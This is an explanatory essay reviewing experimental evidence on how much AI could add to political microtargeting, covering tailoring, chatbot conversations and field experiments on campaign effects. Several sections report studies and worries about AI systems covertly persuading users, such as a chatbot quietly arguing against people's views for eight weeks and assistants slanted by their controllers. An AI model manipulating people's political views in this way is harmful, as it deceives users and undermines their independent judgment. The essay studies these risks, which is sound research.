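# How much AI could add to political microtargeting: the evidence from campaign experiments

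## What political microtargeting is and how its effect is measured

Political microtargeting is the use of data about individual voters to choose whom a campaign contacts, what it says to them, or both. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) divides the online form into three steps: a campaign collects personal data, uses them to find groups likely to be susceptible to a certain message, and sends those groups tailored messages. The "micro" refers to how finely the campaign sorts people. A party that leaflets a whole neighborhood reaches residents who never vote or would never vote for it, while a party that microtargets tries to identify those residents before spending money on them.

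Campaigns targeted voters long before they had large voter databases. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, gives an early example from the US presidential election of 1828, when Andrew Jackson's party workers sought out his supporters and escorted them to the polls. In 1948 Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train to learn what worried each town before he spoke there. By 1980 Ronald Reagan's team was using private polls to decide which of his positions to stress to high-income voters and which to born-again Christians. Campaigns today can target voters using a database that covers nearly every American adult.

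### Selection and tailoring

Jackson's workers were doing selection, which is choosing who hears from the campaign. Truman's observers were helping with tailoring, which is changing the message to fit the person who receives it. A campaign can do either without the other, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

Researchers define "targeting" differently. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, uses "targeting" to mean delivering a message only to its intended audience and "tailoring" to mean designing a message to appeal to that audience. Druckman uses "targeting" only when some feature of the message, its source or its setting matches the recipient, so sending a general appeal to a chosen audience does not count.

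In the United States, both jobs usually start from a voter file, a database of registered voters that companies compile from official records and sell to campaigns. The official records are fairly limited. In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters sells a file that can include, for each past election, the date, the precinct, whether the person voted by mail or at a polling place, and which party's ballot they took. Turnout records show whether someone voted but not for whom, according to the Pew Research Center. Companies therefore add predictions, typically scores from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to favor one party and how likely they are to vote. They also add data from credit bureaus and consumer data firms.

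These additions vary a lot in quality. In *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues compared five companies' files with what members of a national survey panel had said about themselves. On average, the files listed the correct party for 67% of the panelists found in them and the correct race or ethnicity for 79%. Education was missing or wrong 48% of the time, and household income 63%. Low turnout scores could also be far off. In one file, the quarter of panelists with the lowest scores had an average predicted chance of voting of 27%, but 68% of them voted, according to the Pew Research Center.

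Suppose a candidate named Ortiz is running for a seat in a state legislature. Her staff buy the district's voter file, which has 60,000 names. They use selection if they drop everyone who almost certainly won't vote and everyone whose party score puts them firmly in one camp, then mail the remaining 9,000 people the same leaflet. If they instead mail a leaflet about schools to the voters listed as parents and one about property taxes to the others, they are using tailoring.

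Real selection rules look much like the invented one. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule that Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, used for its online advertising against Donald Trump in 2020. Acronym wanted people with a Trump support score between 30 and 70 and a turnout score between 20 and 80. It also wanted people who scored in the lower half for attention to politics or, from July 2020, for the likelihood of having a college degree.

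### Where AI could enter, and what it would have to beat

AI could change this work in five places.

1. Guessing traits from data. A voter file has no entry for personality or for what a person worries about. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, point to models that infer personality as one of the things making microtargeting easier.
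2. Choosing whom to contact. Companies already sell party and turnout scores from statistical models, so the gain from AI here is whatever a better model adds to those scores.
3. Writing many versions. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a separate message for every recipient. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that put each participant's own political and demographic details into the instructions for the model GPT-4, which then wrote a message for that person on the spot.
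4. Holding conversations. A chatbot can answer the objections a voter actually raises. In one of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the chatbot's instructions included the participant's starting opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and the participant's own explanation of it.
5. Cutting cost. If software does work that staff used to do, the same budget pays for more messages. It does not follow that more people will read them.

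For each of these the quantity of interest is uplift, the extra effect a campaign gets with AI compared with the same campaign using the methods it already had. It is a difference between two campaigns with the same candidate, voters and budget:

uplift = (result with AI) − (result with the existing methods)

Suppose 48.0% of the district would support Ortiz if she sent nothing, 48.5% if she ran an ordinary campaign, and 48.6% if she spent the same money on a campaign with AI. The AI campaign would raise her support by 0.6 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between two percentages. Its uplift is only 0.1 pp, because an ordinary campaign would have raised her support by 0.5 pp.

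Studies that find AI messages persuasive usually compare people who read an AI message with people who read nothing relevant. A decent leaflet would also show an effect in that comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that most earlier chatbot experiments had no comparison with a human persuader or with standard campaign practice, so nobody could infer from them that AI poses a greater risk than people already do. The paper's first experiment included a human comparison. Some participants talked with a chatbot about immigration, some watched a video of a teacher arguing the same side, and some watched a video on an unrelated subject.

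The right comparison depends on which of the five uses is being tested. A test of tailoring should compare tailored messages with the single message that works best on average across everyone. An AI system's messages can shift opinion compared with no message even if using information about the reader adds nothing. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single generic AI message.

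### Randomized experiments in surveys and in the field

Researchers measure the effect of a campaign message by randomly choosing who receives it (the treatment group) and who doesn't (the control group). With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things no one thought to measure, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect of the message. Researchers randomize because they can't observe the same voter both with and without the message. Comparing places that saw many ads with places that saw few doesn't solve this problem because, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, campaigns tend to buy ads in competitive districts, which differ from other districts in many other ways.

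An ad's average effect can hide differences between voters. For example, an ad that wins over 1% of voters and repels another 1% has an average effect of zero. To find these differences, researchers compute the average effect separately within subgroups, such as young voters or voters who lean toward one party. Each subgroup has fewer people than the full sample, so these estimates are noisier.

In a survey experiment, the researcher recruits participants, shows them the message and questions them about it, usually straight away. Campaigns run many of these experiments to choose between ads. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 of them from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents. The method is quick and isolates the effect of the message, but it tends to overstate that effect. Aggarwal and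 colleagues list three reasons: participants pay more attention than voters at home would, some may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and questions asked immediately miss any later fading of the effect. Some survey experiments address the last problem by questioning participants again later, as Chen and colleagues did after five weeks.

A field experiment is a randomized test in a real campaign, where voters are free to ignore the message. Acronym's 2020 program, for example, withheld its ads from a random control group of 287,735 voters and assigned another 1,711,547 to the treatment group. The researchers then looked up in a voter file who had voted. They could not see whom anyone voted for, because ballots are secret, so field experiments on persuasion have to survey people afterwards or compare election returns between places.

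People can ignore a campaign's message, which lowers its average effect. If one in ten people on Ortiz's list read her leaflet, and reading it raises their support by 3 pp, the average effect over the whole list is 0.3 pp. Measuring effects this small requires very large samples. When about half of people vote, a turnout experiment needs roughly 500,000 people in each group to bring the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, down to 0.1 pp. The Acronym experiment, with two million people in unequal groups, had a standard error of 0.12 pp on its overall estimate.

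Field experiments also have a weakness, because many of them test a single mailing or ad in the middle of a noisy election. Aggarwal and colleagues quote a pollster who compared this to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking everyone's health. Their own study largely avoids the problem because it delivered an average of 754 ad impressions per person over eight months, but most tests are far smaller. Survey experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of a message in a campaign, and small field experiments may understate the effect of a whole campaign.

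### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller supplied the usual way of thinking about the gap between the two. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* he treats persuasion as two steps: a voter must first receive a message, which means both coming across it and understanding it, and must then accept it. The chance that a message changes a voter's mind is the product of two chances:

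P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, reproduce the model's two main assumptions. People who engage more with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash. The voters who are easiest to reach are therefore often the hardest to persuade. As a hypothetical example, suppose inattentive voters receive a message 10% of the time and accept it 10% of the time they receive it, while the figures are 50% and 6% for moderately attentive voters and 90% and 1% for very attentive ones. The message then changes the minds of 1% of the inattentive, 3% of the moderately attentive and 0.9% of the very attentive.

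In most experiments on AI persuasion, all or nearly all participants receive the message. Chen and colleagues object that real campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention, and that a chatbot that persuades everyone who talks to it will achieve little if hardly anyone talks to it.

In a further step of Zaller's model, called sampling, people answer a pollster's question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily. This is a reason to expect a message's effect to be largest in the minutes after people receive it, which is when most survey experiments measure it.

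In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, the chapter that introduces the model, Zaller acknowledges that it is a simplification. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged that the model's core was still sound but that the book had given too much weight to opinions people state in surveys. He cites research in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions but gave those positions little weight when they voted, so a change in someone's survey answer may not change their vote.

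### Why ratings of persuasiveness mislead

Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. These ratings are easy to collect and compare, but a reader who already agrees with a message can rate it highly without changing their opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate success, because people give respectable answers and the question is hypothetical. Professional judgment is apparently no substitute for measuring opinion change. When researchers asked campaign professionals to predict which of 172 messages would work, the professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

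*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message and being moved by it often go together, but that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. Suppose readers give Ortiz's schools leaflet an average of 7 out of 10 and it moves them 1 pp, while her tax leaflet gets 6 and moves them 2 pp. Among the readers of either leaflet, those who rated it highest may well have moved most. But if Ortiz uses the average ratings to choose between the leaflets, she will print the less persuasive one. Similarly, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two studies of chatbots asking for charitable donations, in which changes in the chatbot's style altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations.

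AI studies differ in whether they measure how persuasive people find a message or how much it changes their opinions. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for grading the political persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on raters' impressions, and note that Anthropic instead asked people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates how many people per 100,000 tailored ads would persuade, but it counts a person as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale.

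### When tailoring can gain anything

Tailoring depends on people responding differently to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts state this as the premise of microtargeting, and they cite research suggesting that such differences are rare. But variation alone isn't quite enough. Suppose half the people on Ortiz's list are parents, and she has her two leaflets. The table gives the rise in support, in percentage points, under three assumptions about how voters respond.

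| Assumption | Leaflet | Parents | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds alike | Schools | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Taxes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parents respond more to both | Schools | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Taxes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each group has its own best leaflet | Schools | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Taxes | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone responds alike, Ortiz should send the schools leaflet to the whole list for a gain of 2 percentage points, and knowing who is a parent doesn't help her. If parents respond more to both leaflets, effects vary, but the schools leaflet is still better for each group, so tailoring still adds nothing. Selection helps if she can afford to mail only half the list, because mailing the parents gains 3 points per person contacted, compared with 2 for a random half.

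Tailoring helps only when different groups respond best to different leaflets. If parents get the schools leaflet (3 percentage points) and the others get the taxes leaflet (2 points), the average effect is 2.5 points, which is 0.5 points more than the best single leaflet achieves. In general, the gain from tailoring is the average effect when each group gets its best message, minus the effect of the single message that works best on average.

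The measured effect of tailoring depends on what it is compared with. If Ortiz had compared her tailored mailing with leaflets handed out at random, which would average 1.5 pp, she would have attributed a gain of a full percentage point to tailoring. Half of that gain would come from dropping the weaker leaflet, which requires no data on individuals, and the other half from matching leaflets to people. Jacobs-Harukawa, whose experiment compared ads chosen by an algorithm with ads chosen at random, separates these two sources of gain as "better advertisements" and "better allocations", and notes that a campaign could find better advertisements with focus groups.

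All this assumes that Ortiz knows who the parents are. If the file labels each group correctly with probability q, the tailored mailing yields 0.5 + 2q points on average, because every mistake sends someone the wrong leaflet. That beats sending everyone the schools leaflet only if q is above 75%. The commercial files in the study by Igielnik and colleagues had people's party right 67% of the time. At that accuracy, tailoring would yield about 1.8 points, and Ortiz would do better to send everyone the schools leaflet.

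## Three views of how much AI adds

Researchers who have read much the same experiments disagree about how much AI could add to microtargeting, and most hold one of three views. The tailoring view is that AI removes the labor that used to limit microtargeting, and that small effects spread over millions of people can decide a close election. The skeptical view is that campaign messages barely change how people vote in general elections, and that making messages cheaper won't change this. The conversation view is that the danger from AI comes mostly from chatbots that argue with people and from whoever controls the assistants people already use.

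### The tailoring view

Tailoring a message requires finding out what a person is like and then writing something that suits them. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, argue that software had already automated the first step, since algorithms can estimate someone's personality from Facebook likes, social media posts or credit card spending. People still had to write each version by hand until LLMs could do that too. Matz and colleagues got tailored ads from ChatGPT with a one-sentence request naming a trait, and they expected such tools to bring an "inflection point" in how widely and effectively people use tailoring. They also suggested that a model might tailor better than a human writer, because people tend to come up with the arguments that would persuade themselves.

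The political version of this worry owes much to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that boasted of swaying voters in 2016 by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, accept that the company most likely exaggerated, but argue that the technology now exists to do what it advertised. They describe a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input beyond a first ad. An LLM rewrites the ad for people with different personalities, and a second model checks that each version suits its intended readers by predicting what sort of person it will attract. They concede that the gain per person is small, but worry that automation lets a campaign apply it to a very large number of people, when fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

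But reaching more people doesn't make a tailored message more effective on each of them. If tailoring adds 0.2 pp among voters who read Ortiz's leaflet, she gains the full 0.2 pp only if the whole district reads it. The argument from scale therefore depends on both wide readership and a real gain per reader. Simchon and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they expect the benefits to go to whoever can best deliver messages to very large populations.

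They cite a review of 702 experimental tests as evidence for a gain per reader. It found that matching messages to people's motivations makes the messages modestly more persuasive (an average correlation of 0.17). Their own studies measured only how persuasive people found the ads. They defend this choice with a meta-analysis in which such ratings were fairly loosely correlated with attitudes or intentions (0.41).

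Much of the dispute over tailoring is about which data the AI is given. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its generic ones. Teeny and Matz replied that this was to be expected, because the model had "simple sociodemographics" to work with instead of "rich psychological characteristics". In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result doesn't show that AI can't improve tailoring. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns hold these data but not personality profiles.

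For a campaign working from a voter file, Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument. It would weaken if campaigns could get psychological data cheaply. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny points to chat histories as a possible source, because people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant and so reveal their private thoughts.

Teeny, one of the view's main advocates, now speaks of an "industrialization of influence". He imagines a tool that searches the hundreds of statements a politician has made and shows each voter only the one closest to that voter's values. He concedes that such hyper-personalization hasn't arrived. For now, Kellogg Insight reports, AI is more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalizing messages.

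*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) is less cautious. It claims a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization" but cites only one experiment, which Salvi and colleagues reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). There is no such consensus. Salvi and colleagues expect LLMs to remove a further limit on microtargeting, the lack of dialogue with voters, and that argument fits the conversation view at least as well.

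### The skeptical view

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, begin with how little any campaign message achieves. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, yet many large experiments on political advertising have found small effects or none. They quote the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who concluded in 2017 that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Simon and Altay argue that the effects are small because most voters have loyalties that long predate the campaign, and new information usually shifts their views only slightly. They say so many people fear otherwise because most of us think other people are more easily influenced than we are.

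AI makes messages cheaper to write, but campaigns still have to pay platforms to deliver them, and voters have no more time to read them than before. Voters already get more messages and ads during an election than they can take in, so Simon and Altay call any additional content "another drop in the ocean".

They also have specific doubts about tailoring. AI companies may learn much more from people's chats than a voter file contains, but Simon and Altay think campaigns are unlikely to get wide access to that information, and many countries would prohibit it. Some voters dislike ads that seem to draw on too much personal information. Simon and Altay also question whether tailoring would be bad for democracy if it worked, since parties have always taken different messages to different groups.

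Campaigns also leave much of the targeting they already have unused. In 2020 official US campaigns used Facebook's most detailed targeting options mainly for highly negative ads, and campaigns around the world spent most of their targeted ad money on ads that used a single criterion, such as gender. Party strategists often override a model's recommendation because of a gut feeling or the candidate's preferences. After the 2024 election Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams had used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails.

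That report weakens another of Simon and Altay's arguments. They point out that the dramatic effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. But elections in which campaigns hardly used AI can't show what happens when campaigns use it a lot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a growing number of US campaigns were experimenting with chatbots that text voters.

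Simon's emphasis has since shifted. In 2025 he and Altay wrote that LLMs were persuasive, though not necessarily more so than the best existing messages. By September 2026, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) thought that models had become very good at persuasion. He still expects that turning this ability into real-world influence will be harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reached a similar position in November. Chatbots beat expert human persuaders in studies, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, yet he finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is already having very large effects, but a much weaker reason to doubt small ones, because detecting a shift of a few tenths of a point in an election would take a very large experiment.

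### The conversation view

People who hold the conversation view mostly agree with the skeptics about tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, David Rand, Christopher Summerfield and their co-authors found that personal data made chatbots slightly more persuasive, while a model's training and instructions mattered much more. They think chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. If so, a chatbot that has a relevant fact for every objection gains little from knowing a voter's personality. They suggested that AI could come to surpass even elite human persuaders, because people can't produce so much information so quickly.

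By June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had found that chatbots were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. This fits the idea that AI's advantage comes from how much information it provides.

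Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that recent chatbots also outperform campaign ads, but their results fit the same explanation less well. Telling models to rely on information made some more persuasive and others less. Conversations with more named sources and numbers didn't produce larger shifts, although that comparison wasn't randomized. Members of this camp therefore agree that chatbots persuade well but are less sure why.

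The camp's larger worry is who controls the models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* warns that a powerful organization with privileged access to the best training methods could use them to shape public opinion. Someone with modest resources could also train a small, openly available model to be at least as persuasive as a leading model from 2024, without any company's safeguards. Either way, people might get worse information, because the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Chen and colleagues fear that malicious actors will take over assistants that people rely on for advice about elections. In Futurism's *Based Voters*, Rand warns that AI companies themselves could change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale".

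AI assistants avoid the attention problem that skeptics raise, because people open them by choice. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information by November 2026. But campaigns don't own these assistants. If the danger comes from AI companies, or from governments or hackers who gain control of their systems, it could greatly affect elections without adding anything to an ordinary campaign's uplift.

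A campaign that wants to use conversation has to get voters to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* calls this a "critical bottleneck" because people may not keep up a demanding political discussion outside a study. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that Rand has made the same point about engagement.

Kalla has moved toward the skeptics this year. In March, in the paper with Chen and Le, he described the growing persuasiveness of LLMs as a potential threat to democratic societies. In November he reported, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026), on a chatbot that quietly argued against people's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks it shifted their views by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly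 persuasive conversation. He concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. His result also makes slanted assistants look less dangerous, though it doesn't show what happens when a user asks an assistant directly whom to vote for.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

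1. How far do campaign messages move votes? Skeptics think that in general elections the answer is close to zero. If they are right, even a message that works 50% better than usual will achieve almost nothing.
2. Does a tailored message beat the best single message? Teeny and Matz expect it to, given rich enough data. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors also expect a gain, but a small one, and Simon and Altay consider the evidence for any gain thin.
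3. Does conversation change the size of the effect? *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no such advantage, a result that Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, presents as a challenge to long-held theories.
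4. Do voters engage? Participants in most of these experiments were paid to read or chat. Skeptics expect few voters to do so unpaid, and holders of the conversation view admit that they don't know.
5. What does the total come to? Simchon and colleagues get a worrying total from a small effect on nearly everyone. Conversation might instead have a large effect on very few people, and the total could then be just as small as the skeptics expect.

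The tailoring view would be hard to defend if a large experiment gave an AI detailed psychological data, measured changes in opinion instead of ratings, and found that tailored messages did no better than the best single message. Another null result from demographic data probably wouldn't persuade Teeny and Matz, but it would still suggest that a campaign with only a voter file has little to gain from tailoring.

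Skeptics would have to change their minds if a field experiment in a general election showed that a campaign using AI won clearly more votes than an ordinary campaign at the same cost. More survey experiments showing that AI is persuasive won't settle the matter, because Simon already accepts this.

The conversation view includes two claims, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. If most voters ignore chatbots that contact them, conversation will add little to a campaign, however well it works on the people who take part. And if a slanted assistant has almost no effect even on users who ask it for voting advice, there will be much less reason to worry about who controls it.

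## How far campaign messages move votes in field experiments

The skeptics base their claim that campaign contact doesn't change how Americans vote in general elections on 49 field experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines these experiments, of which 40 already existed and nine were new. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, television, online ads, leaflets and home visits (canvassing). A few of the studies compared groups that happened to be similar instead of assigning voters at random.

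### The estimate of zero

In the 40 earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 pp. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, runs from −0.29 to 0.55 pp. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is therefore that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Where the data allowed, they estimated the effect on people the campaign reached, so the average over a campaign's whole list would be smaller.

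This average depends heavily on one experiment. Pooling gives more weight to more precise studies, and a mail experiment that Alan Gerber reported in 2004, with an effect of 0.01 pp, receives about 72% of the weight. Without it, the average is about 0.4 pp, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. That estimate is still small, but the other older studies are too imprecise to distinguish no effect from an effect of one point, which would be enough to decide some elections.

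The older evidence was weakest on personal contact. The eight existing studies of personal contact close to an election found an average effect of −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, even though canvassing raises turnout more than most other methods and might be expected to persuade best too. Kalla and Broockman ran their nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organization, to fill this gap.

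Working America first recruited voters by mail to take online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then went to their homes and delivered either a persuasive script or a placebo script to those who answered the door. The researchers compared the two groups in later surveys. Because everyone in both groups had opened the door, a null result couldn't be due to voters never receiving the message.

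The persuasive script already had two features people now expect from AI, conversation and tailoring. The canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Even so, the experiments that measured support in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found no clear effect, with an average of about −0.25 percentage points and a standard error of 1 point. Combining the new studies with the old ones gave an estimate of 0.58 points for personal contact near an election, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

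Working America's canvassers were able to persuade voters. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visits. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points.

### Why primaries and ballot measures differ

Campaigns had larger effects in elections without party labels. The average effect was 3.2 percentage points on ballot measures (interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 points in primaries (interval −1.4 to 10.4). Kalla and Broockman describe both effects as clearly significant, but the pooled interval for primaries includes zero. The most precise primary study, a test of mail, found an effect of 1.4 points. The evidence on ballot measures is firmer, although 12 of the 23 estimates come from a single mail experiment.

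Their explanation is that most voters can already infer what they need to know from a candidate's party. In a general election, a Democrat who learns the Democratic candidate's position on taxes will usually agree with it, and would have voted for that candidate anyway. Few voters now hold views that give them a reason to favor the other party. By the last weeks of a campaign, people have also learned most of what a leaflet could contain from the news, and they remember the parts they care about. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have to choose on some other basis, and new information can matter more.

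Kalla and Broockman doubt the alternative explanation that voters in general elections hear so much from campaigns that one more message makes no difference. Most of the primaries and ballot measures in their data were also competitive, and few voters in the canvassing studies had a persuasive visit from anyone else. The null result also can't be due to the two sides' messages canceling out, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group can't aim a reply at them alone.

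A test within one state fits the party-label explanation. While canvassing in North Carolina, Working America left flyers about two other races. The flyers raised support by about 9 percentage points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and about 3.5 points in the race for governor, and only the first result was statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is uncertain, and some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey.

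Broockman and Kalla later tested whether party loyalty explains these small effects. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (2023) reports four survey experiments they ran with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. If loyalty makes voters ignore new information, it should matter little which candidate a message is about. But messages about less familiar candidates should persuade more if voters take in new information and already have most of it. The results favored this second explanation. Specific information about Joe Biden was especially persuasive, according to Grossmann's (2022) summary, *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*.

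This explanation is more hopeful for campaigns. If loyalty were the whole explanation, better messages wouldn't help much in a general election. But if voters are hard to move because they have already heard what campaigns tell them, an AI system could help by finding something new to say. It would have more opportunity to do this for Ortiz, whom most of her district has never heard of, than for a presidential candidate.

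### Two exceptions in general elections

Kalla and Broockman found two situations in which persuasion in a general election seemed to work. In one, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a group worked hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. Many of them mistakenly thought the Republican senator consistently shared it too. The group mailed a correction only to the voters it had identified, and this moved their votes by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6.

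That result depended on selecting voters by their own survey answers. Most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign can't do this for a whole electorate, and predictions from a voter file are a poor substitute. An AI model that could accurately guess these answers from other data would remove that obstacle, but the campaign would still need an opponent who disagrees with the voters on something they care about. Kalla and Broockman know of only two other statistically significant effects close to a general election in which the party cue was present and persuadable voters had been sought out in advance. Both came from Working America's 2016 campaigns, where early experiments had shown which voters to target. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be due to chance.

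The other exception was early contact. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and the effect was measured immediately, it averaged 2.1 pp, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.5. Excluding one study of seven kinds of advertising raises the average to 3.2 pp. Four experiments also measured the same voters again later, and three of those campaigns tried the same kind of contact closer to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

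| Election and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislatures, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the four immediate effects were statistically significant. The television effect was gone within a week. However, the later estimates have standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, so a point or two of the original effect could have survived in any of these elections. The experiments are good evidence that most of an early effect disappears, but not that all of it does.

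Most experiments on AI persuasion resemble the first column of the table because they test a message outside a campaign and measure its effect immediately. Even large effects measured this way could disappear by election day.

### Small effects from nearly every presidential ad

Even if ads have a small average effect, they could have large effects on particular kinds of people, which would leave room for tailoring. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this in 2016 in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Over 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed new presidential campaign ads to representative samples of Americans, usually of 1,000 people, while a control group watched a car insurance ad. They ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people, using the same questions and analysis throughout.

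The ads improved opinions of the candidate they supported, or worsened opinions of the one they attacked, by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. As in other survey experiments, even these small estimates probably overstate the ads' effect on voters at home.

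Effects also varied little. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, ads from outside groups did about as well as ads from the candidates, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Only one of the four analyses showed some sign that ads lost strength as the election approached. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant experiments, readers would have seen a handful of large effects in opposite directions, and theorists could easily have invented reasons why those ads worked on those dates.

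This is discouraging for tailoring, because party is among the most useful things a campaign can learn from a voter file, and it didn't predict who would respond. But the evidence is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The estimated difference between Democrats and Republicans in how far an ad moved their votes was 1.1 pp, with a standard error of 1.0. A true difference of 2 pp, nearly three times the average effect, would fit these data. The researchers also grouped people by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, but not by the traits Teeny and Matz expect to matter, personality and the issues people worry about.

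Even so, the small average limits how much tailoring could achieve. If matching ads to viewers made them 50% more effective, an effect of 0.7 pp would become 1.05 pp. That is a gain of 0.35 pp among people who watch the whole ad, before any of the effect fades. To gain several points, tailoring would have to make ads several times as persuasive as those professionals produce for presidential campaigns.

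### Two tests of whole digital campaigns

Most of the field experiments above tested one contact. Two larger ones tested months or weeks of online advertising.

Acronym spent $8.9 million on its 2020 program against Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that eight months of its ads in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This is one of the few null results in the field precise enough to rule out an effect as small as a third of a point.

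There was still some evidence that the ads may have sent some voters to the polls and kept others at home. Turnout rose by 0.4 pp among voters whose support scores leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those whose scores leaned toward Trump. The 0.7 pp difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The researchers had planned to divide voters by party registration, but used Trump support scores because registration was missing for 72% of them. The gap was larger, at 1.0 pp, among people who voted early, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

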